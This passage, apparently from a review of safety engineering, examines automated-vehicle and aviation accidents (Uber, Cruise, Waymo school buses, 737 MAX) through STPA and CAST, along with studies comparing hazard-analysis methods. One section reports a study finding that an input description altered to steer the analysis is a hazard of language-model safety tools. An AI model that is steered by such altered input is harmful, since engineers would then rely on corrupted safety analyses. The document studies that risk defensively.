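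Indonesia's investigators concluded in their 2019 final report that a repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, which was wrong by about 21 degrees. The cause of the second false reading is still disputed. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) considered a bird strike more likely. A working sensor would have prevented each crash.

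Failure modes and effects analysis covers what happens if such a sensor fails, and Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS activation. Boeing rated the danger two levels below catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. The NTSB found in a 2019 safety report that Boeing had not tested this assumption together with the other alarms that a false reading sets off. Looking for failures had therefore led analysts to the right event, but they underrated its danger because they were wrong about how pilots would respond.

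The false reading gave MCAS a wrong process model. The Lion Air pilots had one too, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS from the first crash and cut power to the motor that moves the tail. At their speed they could not move the tail by hand, so they restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once per event.

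### Uber in Tempe, 2018: a classification that kept changing

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 final report reconstructs the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg by radar and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
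| 2.6 s | Changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | Changed to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Changed to "bicycle", predicted a collision and started a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | Began to slow the car gently and sounded an alarm |

The classifier was presumably a learned component, and it was wrong throughout. But the software had detected an object in plenty of time, and people's design decisions turned the classifier's errors into a collision. The software discarded the object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, so it could not track the object's steady movement across the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms, and relied on a safety driver to take over in the meantime, but the driver was looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later simulated the encounter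 20 times with small variations, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

No component failed in the Tempe crash either. The software's process model showed a stationary object or a bicycle travelling along the lane, while the safety driver's showed an empty road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists issues that include oversight of the safety driver, the company's safety culture, and state and federal policy on testing.

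### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a misread collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers hired to investigate found that its software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Clearing the lane is a sensible safety measure after a minor side collision, and the robotaxi carried it out correctly, but it was dangerous here because the software had misidentified the collision.

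The investigators' public report does not establish whether the part that misread the collision was learned. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car moved almost instantly, before remote staff could assess what had happened. A rule that the car must stay put until someone had checked underneath would have protected the pedestrian even though the car had misclassified the collision. Cruise later recalled the software, and the legal paper *Operational Agency* (2026) takes the recall as confirmation that the safety design was defective.

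Regulators also had a wrong process model, because Cruise did not volunteer that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Investigators hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 and 2026

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped, and Georgia has a similar law. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its left side while children were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

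Waymo first told Reuters that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to The Autopian's *Waymo Robotaxis Under Investigation For Screwing Up What Should Be The Easiest Thing To Not Screw Up*. The company's December recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a different problem. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and commanded the car to drive on.

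The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions. Its engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company believed the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained of five more violations since Waymo had reported its update on 5 November. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, which weakens the evidence against the fix. Later violations are harder to explain this way. In early December, the district provided seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation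 News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of these, on 12 January 2026, is unusually well documented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered. Nobody was hurt.

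In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* in Claims Journal (2026). But the defective release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA's evaluation stayed open for almost a year afterward. The weekly rate could therefore have halved and most incidents would still have come after the fix. NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but school buses hardly run for part of that period. The NTSB has not yet published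 a probable cause.

### One defect or several?

The recall explains only some of the incidents. It describes cars that yielded and then moved off, but Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. The recall doesn't explain the January incident either, because as far as the record shows, the car moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. Correcting the feature for priority vehicles could not have prevented that.

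An older problem may also have contributed. The Austin district's videos show 20 illegal passes, counted from the first week of classes in August 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The release that Waymo blames was not in wide use until mid-September, so any pass in the first weeks of term probably had another cause.

Waymo said its cars "proceeded cautiously" when nobody was in their path, as quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. But Reuters describes one car that stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

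It is unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Koopman divides the 24 violations in Austin by the 200 cars Waymo has there to get 12%, and compares this with about 1% for cars driven by people. But Waymo's fleet averaged around 1,000 miles per car per week in late 2025, while a typical private car in the US covers little more than 200. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from twelvefold to less than threefold. This estimate assumes that both groups meet school buses equally often per mile.

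### A CAST analysis of the January incident

CAST, Leveson's method for analysing past accidents, also works for an incident that hurt nobody. The loss to prevent is the death or injury of a child. The hazard is that a car moves past a bus while children may be crossing, so the constraint is that the car must stay stopped until the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its stop arms. The main controllers were:

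| Controller | What it did | Process model | Reason or missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Stopped, sent a question, then drove on | Uncertain at first, then "no active signals" | It treated one reply as enough |
| Remote assistant | Replied "No" | Not a school bus, or signals off | Not public |
| Waymo's managers | Kept the cars running in school hours | The fix had made the cars better than human drivers | They relied on the company's own analysis |
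| School district | Issued citations and asked Waymo to pause | Accurate once staff had reviewed the video | Its bus drivers had reported nothing |
| NHTSA | Investigated and received the recall report | Depended on the media and Waymo | It had no routine count of violations without a crash |

An investigator using CAST would try to explain why "No" could have seemed right to the assistant, rather than treat the assistant as the sole cause. The question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so doubt about either could have led to the same answer. Four vehicles had driven past the bus by the time the assistant replied, which might have suggested that it was not loading. The image may also have been poor, or may have been captured between flashes of the bus's lights. The NTSB can check these guesses against Waymo's recordings and an interview with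 the assistant.

The software's part is clearer. The car was empty and had already reached a safe state. A wrong "Yes" would have caused a short wait, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child, yet either reply took effect at once. Waymo could require separate answers about the bus and its signals, allow "I can't tell", and keep the car stopped unless the camera data matches the assistant's answers. Koopman suggests the blunter rule of treating every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its lights show.

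The managers had the simpler option of keeping Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon, as the district had demanded in its November letter. Waymo declined. The January incident happened at 7:55 in the morning, so a pause would have prevented it, whatever its technical cause. Koopman argues that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operational design domain until it could handle them. He adds that the district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

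Waymo had some grounds for the decision to continue. It had found and corrected a specific defect, and had compared its cars with human drivers, who pass Austin's school buses about 7,000 times a year. Commercial pressure may also have influenced the decision. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a Waymo director says the company needed "confidently assertive" cars to expand in San Francisco. A feature that keeps cars from blocking buses is consistent with that aim, but nothing in the record links the policy of assertive driving to the defect.

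The outer control loops were weak as well. The district had cameras on 519 buses but looked for Waymo's cars only after the news from Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin. Tickets cost $300 and seem to deter human drivers, since about 98% of those who received one in the autumn term did not receive another. For Waymo, 24 tickets would come to $7,200, too little to influence a company of its size. In a follow-up article, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman proposes a system like the points on a human driver's licence, under which repeated violations could force a company to suspend operations.

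CAST produces more remedies here than the recall did, but it does not explain why the new prediction method misjudged waiting cars.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Written rules | Learned components | What broke | Wrong process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Conditions for braking | None | Nothing | Braking software: still flying. Crew: headwind |
| 737 MAX | MCAS | None | Angle sensors gave false readings | MCAS: nose too high. Lion Air crew: did not know of MCAS |
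| Uber | Discarded tracks, one-second delay | Presumably the classifier | Nothing | Software: not crossing the road. Safety driver: road clear |
| Cruise | Pull over after a minor collision | Public record unclear for collision detection | Nothing | Software: side impact. Regulators: no dragging |
| Waymo | Probably the feature for priority vehicles | Probably the prediction of other road users | Nothing known | Software: blocking the bus, or bus inactive. Assistant: bus inactive |

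In four of the five cases, investigators have reported no broken part that caused the event. Only the 737 MAX crashes would clearly have been avoided if every part had met its specification, and even there the design let one bad reading trigger repeated movements of the tail. The cases therefore count against any analysis that looks only for parts that break. Every case also involved at least one wrong process model, which supports Leveson's claim that they are common.

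The Uber and Cruise accidents are weaker evidence for the control view against people who assure learned components. Smith and colleagues already count an output as hazardous even when nothing has failed, and ISO 21448 covers insufficient performance. Under this wider definition, Uber's classifier and Cruise's collision detection both contributed to the accidents as components. An AMLAS team might have required Uber's classifier to recognise pedestrians away from crossings, and testing against that requirement could have exposed the problem before anyone died. The requirement would not have removed the one-second delay, which was part of the surrounding system.

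Volvo's disabled brake supports the case for verified guards, because this simple, independent check would probably have saved Herzberg if it had been active. Warsaw complicates that case. The landing conditions were themselves a guard, meant to prevent spoilers and reverse thrust in flight, but they blocked the right command. Cruise's pull-over was also meant as protection, but it caused harm. Guards therefore need their own hazard analysis, as the Air Force team found with its wingman.

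Five cases are too few to show how often such failures happen. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and none of the school bus incidents is known to have injured a child. A statistical assessment would need the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo and human drivers. That rate is worth having, but it would not have shown Waymo that it should split its question to the assistant in two.

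### Selection and hindsight

These cases are famous partly because their causes were surprising. A crash caused by a burst tyre rarely leads to a long public investigation. *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment* (2025) counts 3,566 crashes involving automated driving systems in NHTSA's data from August 2021 to February 2025, and the Cruise case is only one of the crashes from those years. Even if the five cases had been drawn at random, finding no broken part in four of them would be compatible with a true share of such accidents anywhere from 28% to 99%.

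Waymo's other recalls are a slightly less selective sample. They cover collisions with chains and gates (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*), cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)), and cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In STPA's terms, the first is a fault in the process model and the second is a fault in the control algorithm. The newest recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, for entering closed freeway lanes and for not staying stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

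All of these problems lie in how the software behaves. But software recalls are poor evidence of how often parts fail, because a company that owns its fleet can replace a faulty sensor on one car without recalling the rest.

Hindsight is a particular problem for the control view, because investigators who know the outcome can nearly always name a constraint that would have prevented it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run out between stopped vehicles. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and it braked. An analyst could still call this inadequate control because the car could have driven more slowly or avoided the street at drop-off time. But the label explains little if it fits every accident. A more useful test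 is whether the analyst can name a specific missing control that a reasonable designer could have asked for beforehand. The district's request for a pause passes that test, because it came almost two months before the January incident.

A random sample of crashes and near misses would give better data than a list of notorious ones. Two teams would independently judge whether restoring a part to its specification would have prevented each event, using definitions fixed in advance. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) describes a similar analysis of human driving, which examined the causes of 135 pedestrian crashes in Florida. For driverless cars, the teams would also need software versions, sensor logs and records of exchanges with remote assistants, most of which companies keep private.

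NHTSA's recall query could provide a small test of this kind. If most of the later school bus incidents share the defect that Waymo recalled, the main problem was a component that the company failed to repair. If they have several causes, such as wrong answers from assistants, unseen signals and cars that never slowed, repairing one component could not have been enough, and the case for analysing the whole control structure is much stronger.

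## Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

Even if most accidents come from inadequate control, STPA may not be the best way to foresee them. The Uber crash in Tempe is easy to describe in STPA's terms in hindsight, but that does not show that an STPA team would have thought of it in 2017, or that a team using another method would have missed it. The *STPA Primer* nevertheless claims that the causes STPA identifies are a superset of those that other techniques identify. If so, a project that used STPA well could drop its other hazard analyses without missing any causes they would have found.

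The claim is easier to defend in theory than in practice. STPA's fourth step includes scenarios in which a safe command has no effect, so "the software commands braking, but the brakes do not respond" covers every possible failure of the brakes, including a leaking hydraulic line. But a team can write that scenario without thinking of the hydraulic line, while an FMEA team reaches the line when it works through the list of parts. The only way to learn which hazards analysts find with each method is to have them use the methods and compare the results.

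### A hidden accident at a nuclear plant

Supporters of STPA often cite a comparison of hazard analysis methods by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded mainly by electricity companies. The methods were applied to a high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into a reactor that is losing coolant. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* call the comparison a "blind study" of which methods could identify an accident. In Leveson's account, experts in each method analysed a real plant design without knowing that an accident had happened at a plant of that design, and only the STPA analysts found the scenario behind it.

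EPRI's own engineers gave a less one-sided conclusion in November 2014, when they presented their work on six approaches to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Subcomittee Meeting* (2015), they compared the methods' strengths and said that no single one was sufficient. Their four main approaches were STPA, event trees (which follow an initial fault through the successes and failures of each safety system) and two forms of FMEA. One form starts from individual pieces of equipment, while the other works back from effects to causes, so two studies of "FMEA" may have tested quite different procedures.

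The two accounts are compatible. The minutes do not mention the hidden accident, and STPA could have been the only method to reveal it while missing hazards that other methods found. EPRI's conclusion is evidence against the superset claim, but it is not decisive, because EPRI also wanted to include digital controls in probabilistic risk assessments. STPA could be insufficient for that even if it found every hazard.

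Keeping the accident secret strengthened the design because no one could benefit from hindsight. But one accident is a very small test. If six methods were equally good, and exactly one was bound to find the accident only because of its analysts' skill or luck, there would be a one in six chance that it was STPA. Engineers at a US national laboratory later took EPRI's conclusion as a reason to combine STPA with fault trees in a single process for digital plant controls.

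### Students, train doors and anti-lock brakes

The results of a study with many analysts depend less on the skill of one team. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 bachelor's and master's students use STPA, fault trees and FMEA to find software safety requirements for a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The students found more distinct requirements with STPA than with the other two methods, but STPA took them longer. Both differences were statistically significant. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy the students found them to understand or use.

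This is better evidence than EPRI's single accident, but the task suited STPA. STPA's constraints on controllers are very close to software requirements, whereas an analyst has to do more work to derive requirements from an FMEA table. FMEA might have done better if the comparison had counted dangerous hardware faults. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also developed XSTAMPP, a software tool for STPA. Their result still counts, but a replication by people with no stake in any of the methods would be stronger evidence.

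Sun, Li and Zio (2022) compared four methods on an automatic emergency brake, in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*. FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is Hollnagel's technique for finding how ordinary variations in the way people and machines work can combine into an accident. The paper discusses each method's advantages and how analysts could combine them, but doesn't name a best one. It is useful for choosing a method, but it is weak evidence about what each one misses, because a team that applies all four can use what it learns about the brake from the first method when applying the others.

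### What flight testers gained, and what it cost

*An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, by McCafferty and Bumgardner, describes how STPA worked for a team that had never used it. The team was preparing to test a 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers, controlled by a pilot on the ground. They analysed 33 control actions and found 73 ways these could be unsafe.

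One of the problems found involved the display for the automatic guidance system. An indicator showed whether the system was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it was in control. A pilot could therefore hand over control without noticing that the system had failed to take it. The indicator was working as designed, so an analyst who looked only for failures would have had no reason to record the problem.

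Drawing the control structure was useful in itself. The team assumed that a "datalink management unit" was a controller until the design engineers explained that it was a network switch. McCafferty and Bumgardner also found that leaving out probabilities made people consider the circumstances in which an operator might do something, instead of saying that an operator never would.

One paper concludes that STPA is likely to identify more risks than the team's usual test hazard analysis, but this is the team's judgement, and the paper does not list what each method found. It also reports that STPA made it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures. The team left component failures out of the STPA because an earlier analysis had covered them, so the project relied on both kinds of analysis.

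McCafferty and Bumgardner needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they were comfortable with STPA, and the analysis took much longer than the usual one. This is hard to reconcile with Leveson's claim that STPA needs far fewer resources than traditional techniques. The students' experience also counts against the claim, at least for beginners. Part of the disagreement may come from what people compare STPA with. The testers' usual method is a worksheet exercise, whereas a full FMEA of an airliner has to cover a vast number of parts.

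STPA could save reviewers time even if it does not save analysts any. An NRC document suggests that the agency could use STPA to simplify its guidance on digital controls, because the method connects an analysis closely to the regulations.

### A robot that supports patients during mammography

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used two methods on the same prototype, MammoBot, and recorded which method led to each change. MammoBot has two robotic arms that hold patients who lack the upper-body strength to stay in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold them because of the radiation.

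The team first applied SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP for computer-based systems. Analysts take each step of a process and ask what happens if it is missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They then applied STPA. Adding up the changes by method gives:

| Change | From SHARD alone | From STPA alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing requirements refined | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements added | 3 | 3 | 2 |

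SHARD contributed to 20 of the 27 requirements and STPA to 14. This difference largely reflects how Stefanakos and colleagues divided the work, so it doesn't show that SHARD is the better method. They used SHARD for technical and procedural faults, and limited STPA to unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient so that it would not repeat SHARD's findings. A full STPA would also have treated the robot's software as a controller, and would probably have produced some of the requirements credited to SHARD.

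The kinds of hazards each method found are more informative than the number. SHARD led to checks for incorrect or outdated posture data. STPA identified two other risks: a radiographer who accepts the patient's posture before it is stable, and a patient who moves before the arms have returned to a safe position. It also led to a rule that the radiographer must check the patient's wellbeing before every exposure. Stefanakos and colleagues believe that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. That is plausible, but they did not test it, because they used neither method alone on the whole system.

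### Few of the systems could learn

These comparisons provide very little evidence about learned components. The plant controls, the train doors, the anti-lock brakes and the collision avoidance system all ran on logic engineers had designed. The brake that Sun and colleagues analysed calculates how sharply to slow down, so it is more like the written rule than like Chae and colleagues' network. McCafferty and Bumgardner mention no learned component in the model aircraft. MammoBot reconstructs the patient's posture from thermal images, which could well involve machine learning, but none of its 27 requirements mentions training data.

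Two studies come closest to being exceptions. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues carried out a partial FMEA and STPA of image generators, and Qi and colleagues rated their own method, DeepSTPA, against STPA for a learned braking system.

Results from rule-based systems may not carry over to systems that learn. STPA's search for causes worked less well on the learned brake than on the written rule, so the size of any advantage on train doors is weak evidence of its size on a neural network.

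### No answer key

Nobody has a complete list of the hazards of a real car or power plant, so researchers can count the hazards each team found but can't tell how many all the teams missed.

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their solution works here in principle. If one team finds *a* hazards, a second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

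*N* = *ab*/*m*

Suppose an STPA team finds 40 hazards and an FMEA team finds 30, with 20 in common. The estimated total number of hazards is 40 × 30/20, or 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten remain. The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a hazard the first team found than one it missed. But both teams find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the true number of missed hazards is probably higher. The estimate is useful as a warning that the lists are incomplete, but it can't prove that they are nearly complete.

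The number of hazards an analysis finds depends on how finely the analysts divide them. One team might write "the car brakes too late for a pedestrian", while another writes separate entries for adults, children and cyclists. The second list is three times as long but may lead to the same requirement. It could also be better if it makes someone ask about children on scooters, so a researcher has to read the entries as well as count them.

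The analysts' skill is just as hard to separate from the method. Leveson objects that inexperienced teams often did the STPA part of comparisons badly. The objection is reasonable, but supporters can use it to excuse any poor result if they raise it only afterwards. It also applies to the methods STPA is compared with, since a weak fault tree doesn't represent fault tree analysis fairly either.

### Hazard analysis by language model

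Language models could remove much of the labour from STPA, because much of the work is going through every combination of command and type of unsafe control action. *Can Large Language Models Assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) tested ChatGPT by asking it about the causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system. Diemert and Weber graded its answers and concluded that such models might be useful to human analysts. Qi and colleagues then used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand. They judged it too unreliable without human intervention, but found that it could outperform human experts when people designed the collaboration carefully. These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models of 2026 are far more capable.

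In 2025, Hong, Timperley and Kästner proposed making this kind of analysis routine for ordinary software. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* demonstrates the idea on a hiking-trail recommendation app built on a language model. GPT-4o helped the researchers list 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model then merged the hazards into 50.

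Some of the 50 hazards listed are useful, such as the app recommending trails during dangerous conditions. Others are not hazards in Leveson and Thomas's sense. For example, that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard" is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues warn that developers without safety training may produce superficial analyses with such help. Their paper argues a position and illustrates it, but reports no error rate or measure of agreement with experts.

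*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that leaves less to the model. After the model has proposed the controllers and their commands, ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that combination does not apply. The model therefore cannot skip a type of unsafe action, but it can still leave out a controller or a command when it draws up the control structure.

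The team used models from five developers to analyze an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Nobody checked which of these were real, so it is unclear whether the longer lists contain more real hazards.

Another of their experiments suggests that wording alone can matter a great deal. They gave the same pair of models three descriptions of the same software, with the same components:

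| Length of description | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| 66 words | 60 |
| 227 words | 48 |
| 490 words | 80 |

The longest description led to two-thirds more entries than the middle one, although the software was the same. A comparison of two methods could show a similar gap simply because one team received more detailed documents.

The software analysed in that experiment was the tool itself. Tetteh and colleagues point out that a program that writes safety analyses can also cause harm, for example by citing a standard that does not exist. They applied STPA to their own tool and identified hazards such as a model version that changes without notice and a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis. From these they derived eight rules for running such a tool. When two stronger models later analysed the tool, their output touched on all eight, but the models had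 the rules in their instructions, which makes the result less impressive. However, a weaker pair of models touched on more of the rules without any instructions than with the full set, an average of 4.7 against 3.0 over three runs, so the instructions do not simply supply the answers.

The team also wrote 21 rules for the analysis, such as stating evidence for each item and not inventing standards. With these rules, the tool's average score on 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Following good practice more often makes the tool's output easier to review, but the tool can still miss an important hazard even when its list is well documented.

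Tetteh and colleagues measured agreement only between two automatic checks of which rules an analysis reflected, one that searched for key phrases and one that used a language model as a judge. Agreement was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. No safety engineers scored the same analyses, and Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important validation still missing. Until engineers do this, a language model is a cheap way to get suggestions that a qualified person has to check.

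### A trial that could settle the question

EPRI's test, which hid a real accident from the analysts, is a good model for a larger trial. Organisers would collect designs of systems that later had an accident or a recall, remove everything written after the event, and give each design to several teams using different methods. They would then check whether each team had described the scenario that occurred.

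The trial would have to be much larger than any so far. Even if STPA teams found the accident that later happened in 60% of attempts and FMEA teams in 30%, organisers would need about 42 independent attempts with each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The choice of cases could easily determine the result. Famous software accidents would favour STPA and burst pipes would favour FMEA, so organisers should draw cases at random from a regulator's records. Obscure recalls would be best, because most safety engineers already know what happened at Tempe. Prior knowledge is even harder to rule out with language models, whose training data may include the accident report, so a fair test of a model would use only events that became public after its training ended.

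Teams would need equal time and documents. Supporters of each method should approve its analysts before the trial starts, so that nobody can later blame a poor result on the analysts. Independent engineers who do not know which method produced a list should also judge how many of its other entries describe real dangers. Otherwise a team could win by listing everything it could think of.

For learned components, the organisers would have to add records of the training data, the reward and the tests. They would also have to define success more strictly, because almost any team could write "the network fails to detect a pedestrian" and claim to have predicted the accident. A finding should count only if it would have led the developers to test or collect the kind of input that caused the failure, such as images of children on scooters.

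## Does a hazard analysis stay valid after retraining or learning in service?

A hazard analysis, whatever the method, describes one version of a system in the conditions the team expected. Retraining produces a new version, and conditions can change while the network stays the same.

### Three kinds of change

A model can become more dangerous even if its parameters don't change. As the National Academies point out, a network's error rate rises when the rare cases it handles badly become common. For example, a network might miss 1% of ordinary pedestrians and 20% of people on electric scooters. If one person in 1,000 is on a scooter, the network misses 1.02% of people overall. If a scooter hire company arrives and the share rises to one in 20, it misses 1.95%. A driver whose car has braked for them twice may also begin to watch the road less.

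In periodic retraining, developers replace one frozen network with another. Any of the weights may have changed, so they have to repeat the earlier tests. In RL-STPA, they also revisit the hazard analysis after each round of training.

Learning in service also changes the control structure. The learning algorithm does part of the developer's job, because it alters the braking software without anyone approving a release. Analysts therefore have to treat it as a controller with its own unsafe control actions, such as making the brake less sensitive after a dirty sensor causes a series of false alarms.

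| Part of the analysis | Frozen model, changing world | Periodic retraining | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses, hazards, constraints on the whole car | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid |
| Control structure | Check for new operators or rules | Valid unless the network gains new commands | Add the learning algorithm |
| Unsafe control actions | Add new contexts | Add new contexts | Add those of the learning algorithm |
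| Loss scenarios | Redo those that involve the changed conditions | Redo those that involve the network | Cover everything the network could learn |
| Test evidence | Holds only for the old conditions | Repeat the tests | Holds only for the version tested |
| Assumptions about drivers and operators | Check regularly | Check at each release | Check continuously |

The first row would change only if the system acquired a new use or new stakeholders.

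### A retrained brake that is hit from behind

Suppose the learned brake sometimes reacts late in rain, and its developers retrain it with a larger penalty for late braking. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the old network commanded full braking 30 metres from a stationary lorry. The new one commands it at 50 metres, and the car stops 21 metres short of the lorry. The new network does better in every forward-collision test.

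Many drivers would have braked for the lorry themselves at about 40 metres, slowing at 5 m/s². The old network never intervened in these stops, but the new one brakes at 8 m/s² before the driver acts. Suppose a second car is following 15 metres behind, and its driver reacts one second after the car ahead starts to slow and can also brake at 8 m/s². The second car can stop with 10 metres to spare if the driver ahead brakes at 5 m/s², but if the network brakes at 8 m/s², the second car hits the car ahead while travelling 8 m/s faster.

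The original hazard covers this collision because vehicles behind count as nearby objects. The table of unsafe control actions already listed full braking on a clear road with a car close behind. It now needs a second context, in which a car is close behind but the road ahead is blocked and gentler braking would be enough. The loss scenario is also new. The network brakes fully at 50 metres because its reward penalises late braking and has no term for following cars.

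The retraining also invalidated the old analysis's assumption that in ordinary stops the driver would brake first, at a rate that people behind were used to. Those people cannot know that the car ahead received new software overnight. Waymo's school-bus defect similarly arose from a release that changed how the software predicted other road users.

### The X-15: a control system that adjusted itself

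The danger of behaviour that changes in use is older than machine learning. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, in air that ranged from dense to almost absent. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain, or how far the control surfaces moved to counter a given rate of rotation. Engineers wrote the rule for adjusting the gain rather than training it on data, but the aircraft's response still depended on what the system had measured in flight.

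NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the rule. The system raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the system was close to instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. This worked well in many respects. The aircraft responded to the pilot in almost the same way across very different conditions, and designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. The system still worked when engineers coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material.

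It also removed cues that pilots relied on. They no longer felt the aircraft's balance change when the landing gear came out, and the nose no longer dropped as the aircraft slowed. More dangerously, a large command could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation. The system then raised the gain when it should have lowered it. In STPA's terms, missing feedback gave the controller a wrong process model.

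On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft to 266,000 feet. At about 90,000 feet on the way up, the motor of an experiment in the wing-tip pod began to arc, disturbing the electrical system for almost three minutes. The experiment had flown with the same motor at lower altitudes without trouble, and NASA (2015) reports that the designers assumed it would be safe at any altitude.

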